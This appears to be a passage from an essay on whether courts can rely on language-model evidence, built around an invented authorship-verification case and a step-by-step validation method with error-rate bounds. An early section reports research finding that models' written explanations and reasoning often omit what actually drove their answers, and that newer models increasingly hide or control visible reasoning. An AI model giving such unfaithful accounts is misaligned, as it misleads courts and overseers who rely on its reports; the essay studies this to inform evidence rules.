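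METR has disagreed with the company that gave it access. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These disagreements are good evidence of METR's independence, and better evidence than a declaration that it had no conflict of interest.

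Other companies besides Anthropic allow such reviews. Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models for a report on the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that built them, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's statements. Each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared, but none had editorial control. All of this access is voluntary and has gone to a few organizations concerned mainly with large-scale risks, while public defenders have no comparable access.

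### Explaining how an answer came about

If asked why it named "T", the model will probably produce a clear and persuasive explanation. The explanation might cite a message about "the thing", a payment two days later and a change of subject when a third person joined the chat. But it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models several multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A), then asked a new one. The models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint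 in only 25% of those cases.

The problem persists in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that the latest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. METR (2026) lists its own research on a similar ability in a June progress report.

The model's explanation is still useful as a list of things to check. An expert can read the three passages and decide whether they support the conclusion. If they do, the expert can base that opinion on the messages, and the court no longer has to rely on the model. But if the case for "T" depends on subtle patterns across 20,000 messages that no person could confirm, the explanation adds very little.

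People also often give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they made a decision, but an opponent can question a human expert under oath about earlier cases, training and alternative explanations. A chatbot will answer similar questions fluently, but its answers may have no more connection to the original result than its first explanation did.

For such cases, the committee's draft note would let low error rates in validation studies make up for the missing explanation. This is reasonable, and courts already accept it elsewhere. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug-detection dog's performance in controlled training or certification can be enough reason to trust its alert, although nobody can explain exactly how the dog does it. But the Court was deciding whether police had grounds for a search, which requires less proof than a conviction.

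An overall error rate can replace an explanation only if it also holds for cases like the one in dispute. Suppose a model misreads 20 of 1,000 test messages, an error rate of 2%. Fifty of the messages contain heavy slang, and the model misreads 10 of those. Its error rate is therefore 20% for slang and about 1% for the other 950 messages. If the messages to "T" are full of slang, the 2% figure understates the risk of a misreading tenfold.

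An expert who understood an ordinary program's method might have predicted this weakness. Without an explanation of how the system works, testers have to think of the category in advance or happen to notice it in the results. Tests need to match the case more closely when people understand less about the system.

### Guidance from NIST and the Reference Manual

NIST has begun to address some of these problems. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organizations to show that their AI systems are valid and reliable, but gives little detail on how to run a test. In January 2026 NIST released a draft of more practical guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose a suitable benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results.

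In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score: how well a model did on those particular questions, and how well it would do on the wider range of questions they represent. The second is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Courts always need the second, since the question in a real case was not on the test, but it applies only if the case falls within the range that the test questions represent.

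NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate, but it could still help a judge, as laboratory guidelines do in DNA cases. The opposing party could ask an expert which of the recommended practices the testers followed and why they skipped the others. However, NIST wrote the guidance for AI evaluation in general, and automated benchmarks are only one kind of test. A study of how police officers use a model's answers would need a different method.

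The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which is written for judges, at the end of 2025. It is the first edition to include a guide to artificial intelligence, by James Baker and Laurie Hobart. Their guide introduces the technology and the questions that judges may need to ask about it. The manual does not bind courts, and judges can't use it to determine whether a particular model is accurate enough for a particular use.

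### Whether accepted forensic science does any better

A proponent of AI evidence could fairly object that courts have admitted much weaker science for generations. In a 2016 review of forensic methods, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found only two properly designed studies of how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes. In one, examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons, or about 1 in 600. In the other, they made 42 in 995, or about 1 in 24. For matching bullets to guns, the council found only one suitable study, with an error rate of about 1 in 66. It concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from scientifically valid, although courts had accepted it for decades.

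By that standard, general AI models are very well tested. Rival companies and independent groups run them on thousands of questions, publish the results and criticize each other's methods. OpenAI publicly abandoned a benchmark it had helped create. Bite-mark examiners never put their own work through similar testing. It seems inconsistent for a judge to let an examiner testify to a match based on long experience but exclude a model with a measured error rate.

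The objection is right about the quantity and openness of AI testing, but a judge can learn more from two studies of the relevant task than from many studies of other tasks. The fingerprint studies had examiners compare pairs of prints, as they do for courts, and counted the wrong matches. Epoch's work tasks, GDPx and ARC-AGI-3 do not measure how often a model accuses the wrong person after reading someone's messages.

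Courts' past leniency toward forensic examiners also doesn't justify leniency toward AI. Judges would respond better to the council's findings by demanding error rates from fingerprint and firearms examiners too, which Rule 702 already allows. But the comparison does show that judges should not require AI to be perfect. A model that named the wrong person in 1 of 600 realistic test cases would match the examiners in the better fingerprint study, and a judge who admits fingerprint examiners' testimony would need a good reason to exclude an expert who relied on the model.

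## How to test a language-model tool whose output is meant for court

Proponents can avoid many of the gaps that benchmarks leave by testing a tool on the task it will perform in casework. This section works through one example with an invented case, tool and test results.

A contact saved as "T" arranged a gun sale by text from an unregistered prepaid phone. Police have 520 words of T's messages and suspect a man named Cole, whose phone holds 4,000 words that he admits writing. An analyst puts both sets of messages into a program built on a language model, which can return "same author", "different authors" or "inconclusive". It returns "same author" for Cole, and the prosecutor wants the analyst to testify about the result as an expert.

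### What published tests have found

Linguists already compare writing styles in criminal cases. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife on a cruise and emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He copied her habit of using semicolons, but linguists noticed that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

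*GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) built more than 400,000 pairs of German posts from Reddit and Twitter to test whether language models can tell if two texts have the same author. It scored each model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of same-author pairs the model finds with the share of its "same" answers that are right. The best model, an open one that the researchers had trained for the task, averaged 0.83. OpenAI's GPT-5, without task-specific training, scored 0.08 lower than that model on a sample of 480 pairs. Another model without task-specific training scored 0.04, so it found almost none of the same-author pairs. A tool like that could have a very low false positive rate and still be useless, because it would hardly ever answer "same".

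Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, tested how well 47 neural models could tell whether two texts had the same author, using texts in ten languages. With the threshold set so that false positives and false negatives were equally common, the best model had an error rate of 7.6%. But they drew different-author pairs from the whole pool, which could pair a Korean review with an English tweet. Those would be much easier to tell apart than messages from two friends who text in the same slang.

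Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, asked small open models to pick a text's author from a list of labels, with no samples of the authors' writing. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, compared with 33% and about 7% for random guessing. Writing samples help a great deal. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that a larger model given one sample from each of ten authors picked the right one about 85% of the time.

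Current models may do better than these older ones. The court in Cole's case needs a false positive rate for two people with similar backgrounds texting in English, and none of the studies gives one.

### Step 1: State the exact claim

The testers begin by writing down what the tool is supposed to do and when. For example, they might claim that it returns "same author" for no more than 1% of pairs written by different people, under these conditions:

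- both sets are English text messages, each typed by one adult
- the disputed set has at least 500 words and the known set at least 2,000
- the two writers may know each other

Zeng and Nini used about the same amounts of text in their tests on tweets. Text length matters a great deal. In Kiefer and colleagues' tests, the baseline methods' scores rose from about 0.78 on 25-word texts to almost 1 on 900-word texts.

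The third condition matters because Cole's lawyer will probably suggest that a friend or relative wrote the messages. A test on strangers would not address that defence. A broader claim would be more useful to police, but each added condition requires more test cases.

This step has failed if the analyst goes beyond the claim in testimony, for example by saying that Cole wrote the messages. The study can support only a statement about how often the tool gives that answer for different authors.

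### Step 2: Fix the version, prompt and settings

Test results apply only to the configuration tested, so police must use that same configuration in the case. They may not be able to guarantee this if the model runs on a company's servers. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), companies offer fixed version names that suggest a stable model, but they may still change the model or the software and hardware that run it, and outsiders largely don't monitor such changes.

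A laboratory that downloads an open model can keep its own copy. Running that copy locally also keeps private messages off a company's servers. The laboratory need not lose accuracy, since Kiefer and colleagues' best system was an open model that they suggest running locally.

The wording of the prompt needs the same care. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that the template around a question affected models' raw output scores more than the question itself. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites research in which extra spaces or polite phrases changed models' predictions. A longer prompt isn't necessarily better. In Kiefer and colleagues' test, GPT-5 did better with a short question than with instructions to analyze the style first.

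The testers could try ten wordings of the prompt on a separate set of pilot pairs and measure how much accuracy varies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts for this. The testers then choose one wording and keep it. If adding "please" to the prompt changes the tool's answer from "same" to "different" for many pairs, the tool is not ready for a full test.

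In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against turning off a model's randomness merely to reduce variation in its answers. A model that answers "same" in 60 runs out of 100 might answer "same" every time without randomness, which would hide how close the decision was.

The log should contain the full prompt, any hidden instructions the laboratory can obtain, the version, the settings, the date and every answer. If the company's usage records show more runs than the log, someone may have discarded unwelcome answers.

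### Step 3: Build realistic test cases

The testers recruit 300 pairs of friends who agree to share old text messages. Each pair supplies one different-author case, made from 2,000 words by one friend and 500 by the other, and one same-author case, made from two separate sets of messages by one of them.

Including posts by friends makes the test usefully harder, because friends share slang, topics and acquaintances. Models rely partly on content. Kiefer and colleagues found that scores were on average 0.06 lower when the two posts came from different topic areas. If only the same-author pairs in a test mentioned the same people, a model could score well by matching names. Testers can check for this by running a simple program that only counts shared words. If it does nearly as well as the language model, the test can be solved largely by matching words.

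Choosing the different-author pairs is partly a matter of judgment. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains that different ways of pairing texts can produce systematically different likelihood ratios, and that little research shows which is best. An expert should expect questions about the choice.

The messages must also be absent from the model's training data. Old public collections are risky. The Enron emails, for example, became public during the investigation of the company's collapse, and researchers have used them widely ever since. Private messages that volunteers wrote after the developer finished collecting training data are much safer.

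The testers should edit the messages only if police will edit real messages in the same way. Zeng and Nini removed emojis and shortened stretched words such as "sooo" in their text-message data. This made the data consistent, but emojis in real messages might help or mislead a tool, and a test without emojis could not show which.

Some conditions are hard to recreate in a test. Barlow and colleagues point out that texts comparable to a threat may be rare or inaccessible, and the same is surely true of messages from illegal gun sellers. Volunteers could act out a secret sale, but they might write differently when acting. The best compromise is to use ordinary messages for the main test and report the results from a smaller acted set separately.

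If Cole claims that someone imitated him, the test also needs to include imitated writing. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate real people's emails, texts and tweets, and found that the imitations generally failed to fool six authorship-testing methods. Those methods were specialized, so the result doesn't show that a general language model would be equally hard to fool.

### How many test pairs are enough

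A tool that makes no false positives in a test may still make them in casework. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no false positives, 300 independent tests therefore support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. Even a few errors raise the bound considerably:

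| False positives | Upper bound, 300 tests | Upper bound, 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

If a tool makes no errors in a test, the usual formula for error bars wrongly gives a margin of zero, as if the tool were perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such formulas usually understate uncertainty dramatically when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

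The tests must also be independent. Suppose a developer has only 10 message pairs by different authors, runs each one 30 times, and reports 300 tests without a false positive. The runs on one pair involve the same two writers and the same words, so their results tend to agree. If there are m runs per pair and the correlation between runs on the same pair is ρ, then

effective number of tests = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

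With 30 runs per pair and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 300 runs then count as about 19 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%. The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 15.5%. Extra runs hardly help, because at this correlation the 10 pairs can never count as more than 20 tests.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on real results. When 100 maths problems came from only 10 templates, scores varied more than three times as much between samples as when they came from 100 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The textbook formula somewhat underestimated the effect, and a version that reflected exactly how Qiu drew the problems was more accurate.

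The correlation was 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project, so testers have to measure it rather than assume a value. They cannot measure it from a test with no errors, because the results don't vary. Qiu estimates it from separate pilot data. The simplest solution is to combine all the runs on a pair into one answer and count the pair once.

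Repeated runs still make the answer for each pair more stable. In one of Miller's examples, going from one run to two reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Using the same people repeatedly causes a similar problem. Twenty-five volunteers can form 300 different pairs, but each person appears in 24 of them, so one person with an ordinary style could cause many errors. This is why the example needs 600 people. For studies that do reuse people, *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) recommends a Wilson interval, which works for error rates near zero, with an adjustment for the overlap. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate error bars for repeated runs and grouped questions.

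### Step 4: Have outsiders run the test blind

A university team collects the messages and keeps the answers. Police analysts then run the tool as they would in a real case, without knowing which pairs match or how many do. The developer may help install the software but never sees the answers.

The ACLU argued to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that a manufacturer has "every incentive to overstate the tool's accuracy", which is a reason to have someone other than the developer test the tool. A developer's own test may be sound, but a judge would have difficulty telling whether the developer had left out cases the tool handled badly.

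The university team should also slip some test pairs into ordinary casework, formatted like real requests. If the tool does clearly worse on these than on the pairs the analysts knew were tests, the main results are too optimistic. The logs may show why, such as analysts rerunning the tool only when they disliked its first answer.

### Step 5: Set the threshold and the rule for inconclusive answers

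In its comments on Rule 707, the New York City Bar Association asked whether courts would treat a language model as inherently unreliable because it can give different answers to the same prompt. Courts need not do so if the method includes a fixed rule for combining the answers. Here the analyst runs the tool 20 times on each pair of texts. The tool reports "same author" if at least 18 runs give "same", and "different authors" if no more than 2 do. Any other result is inconclusive.

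The testers choose these cut-offs using the pilot pairs and file them with the university before the main test. Kiefer and colleagues also used separate data to set cut-offs for several of their systems, but their formula weights false positives and false negatives equally. A stricter cut-off makes more sense for evidence against a defendant, even though the tool will miss more true matches.

Suppose the main test gives these results:

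| | "Same author" | Inconclusive | "Different authors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs by different authors | 3 | 60 | 237 |
| 300 pairs by the same author | 210 | 60 | 30 |

The tool's false positive rate on the 300 different-author pairs is 3 in 300, or 1%, if the testers count the 60 inconclusive answers as correct. If they leave those answers out, it is 3 in 240, or 1.25%. If they count them as errors, the tool was wrong on 63 of the 300 pairs, or 21%.

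Experts disagree about how to count inconclusive answers when calculating error rates. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) reports that studies of forensic examiners almost always count them as correct. According to *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019), the error rates published from the FBI's fingerprint study left them out. *The Neglected Error* (2024) warns that treating them as harmless can make error rates artificially low, since an examiner can avoid mistakes by declining to decide difficult cases.

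The testers should publish the whole table, including the 60 inconclusive answers, so that either side can calculate the rate it thinks relevant. Counting all 60 as false positives would be misleading, because they did not implicate anyone, but leaving them out would hide how often the tool fails to reach a conclusion.

These results do not support the claim in step 1. The observed error rate is 1%, but the upper bound for 3 errors in 300 tests is 2.6%. The prosecutor can have the analyst state the weaker figure or pay for a larger test. Nobody may raise the threshold to 19 runs out of 20 to eliminate the three errors and then report the same 300 pairs as error-free, because a new threshold must be tested on new pairs.

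### Step 6: Report errors by condition and group

Suppose 40 of the 300 different-author pairs were friends who had learned English as a second language, and all three false positives were among them. The false positive rate for that group is 7.5%, with an upper bound of about 18%. For the other 260 pairs, it is zero, with an upper bound of about 1.1%. If Cole learned English as an adult, the overall 1% rate is badly misleading.

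If the errors had occurred at random, all three would have been in that group in only about one in 450 studies. But testers who check enough groups will eventually find one on which the tool did badly by chance, so they should list the groups in advance. The list should include groups defined by age, dialect, message length and the use of dictation or autocorrect.

Kiefer and colleagues did not investigate whether their systems confuse writers from similar backgrounds, and say they cannot guarantee fairness. Measuring this takes many volunteers. If a tool makes no false positives on a group's 30 pairs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate for that group is still 9.5%. A report that says "no errors" for a small group should therefore also give the upper bound.

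### Step 7: Check that the case falls within the tested range

The analyst now compares the test with Cole's case:

| | Tested range | Cole's case |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed messages | 500 to 1,000 words | 520 words |
| Known messages | 2,000 to 5,000 words | 4,000 words |
| Language | English | English, with some Spanish |
| Time between the two sets | Up to one year | Up to three years |
| People typing on each phone | One | Unknown for T's phone |

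The analyst may be able to fix the time gap easily by using only Cole's messages from the past year, if they still total 2,000 words. The Spanish is a more serious problem. When Kiefer and colleagues trained a model on English tweets and tested it on German ones, it scored 0.12 lower than a model trained on German. Their result is about training rather than messages that mix languages, but it is a good reason not to assume that accuracy carries over between languages. The analyst could remove the messages that contain Spanish, but only if at least 500 words from T remain.

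Whether the result is admissible may depend on how many people used T's phone, much as it depended on the number of DNA contributors in *Ortiz*. If two people took turns using the phone, the tool is comparing Cole's writing with a mixture of two people's writing, and nobody has tested it on such mixtures.

The analyst can also test T's messages by comparing them with known messages from 300 volunteers who could not have written them. If the tool returns "same author" for 12 of the 300, T's style is common enough to match 4% of innocent people, four times the general rate. These comparisons all use the same disputed text, so they are weak evidence of the tool's accuracy in other cases. They are better evidence about this case than the general rate is, provided the volunteers write roughly as Cole's friends do.

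### Step 8: Retest after any change

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a company can alter a model already in use, including training it further, storing its numbers less precisely to save computing power, and rewriting its hidden instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that when a company makes available the probabilities a model assigns to words, outsiders can use them to detect even a single small step of further training.

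Such checks show that something has changed, but not whether the tool has become less accurate. To find out, the laboratory reruns the old and new versions on the same pairs and compares their results on each pair. Miller recommends this kind of comparison because it removes much of the noise caused by some pairs being harder than others. The laboratory should count changed answers as well as total errors, because two versions could each make three errors but on different pairs.

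A new model, prompt or threshold requires a full test on fresh pairs. For a routine software update, rerunning the earlier test may be enough if every answer stays the same. If the laboratory uses a company's servers, it should keep some pairs that it has never sent there, in case the company uses the earlier ones for training.

### Who would pay, and what would remain unknown

Collecting the messages accounts for most of the cost. At $100 each, paying the 600 volunteers would cost $60,000, and a study large enough to support a rate below 0.1% would need 6,000 volunteers and $600,000. Researchers must also remove private details, check who wrote each message and run the blind test. Computing will probably cost much less, because each comparison involves only a few thousand words.

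How much testing a tool needs depends on how the evidence will be used. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) calls the amount of testing a cost-benefit decision, and shows that stronger conclusions generally need more data. A study with an upper bound of 2.6% might be enough to support other strong evidence against Cole, but it would be a poor basis for a conviction that depended mainly on the tool.

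No single defendant or small business could reasonably pay for this testing. The police agency or company that wants to use the tool in many cases should pay, because it can spread the cost over all of them. A public body could test the tool more independently, and its results would be available to both sides. In its comments on Rule 707, the Justice Department worried that hearings would focus on the tool rather than on one expert's opinion, so a single ruling could affect later cases and encourage strategic litigation. That focus on the tool also makes a good public study worth paying for, because every later court could use it.

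Even a study this careful would not show whether the tool is better than a trained linguist unless linguists judged the same pairs, and Kiefer and colleagues note that such comparisons are generally missing from this field. The study also would not explain why the tool matched Cole with T, and it would provide little evidence of how well the tool handles untested kinds of disguise.

A "same author" result would not give the probability that Cole is T, either. In the test, the tool returned "same author" 70 times as often for texts by the same person as for texts by different people. If the false positive rate is really 2.6%, that ratio drops to about 27. If 200 people could equally well have sent the messages and nothing else points to Cole, a factor of 70 raises the probability that he wrote them from 0.5% to only about 26%.
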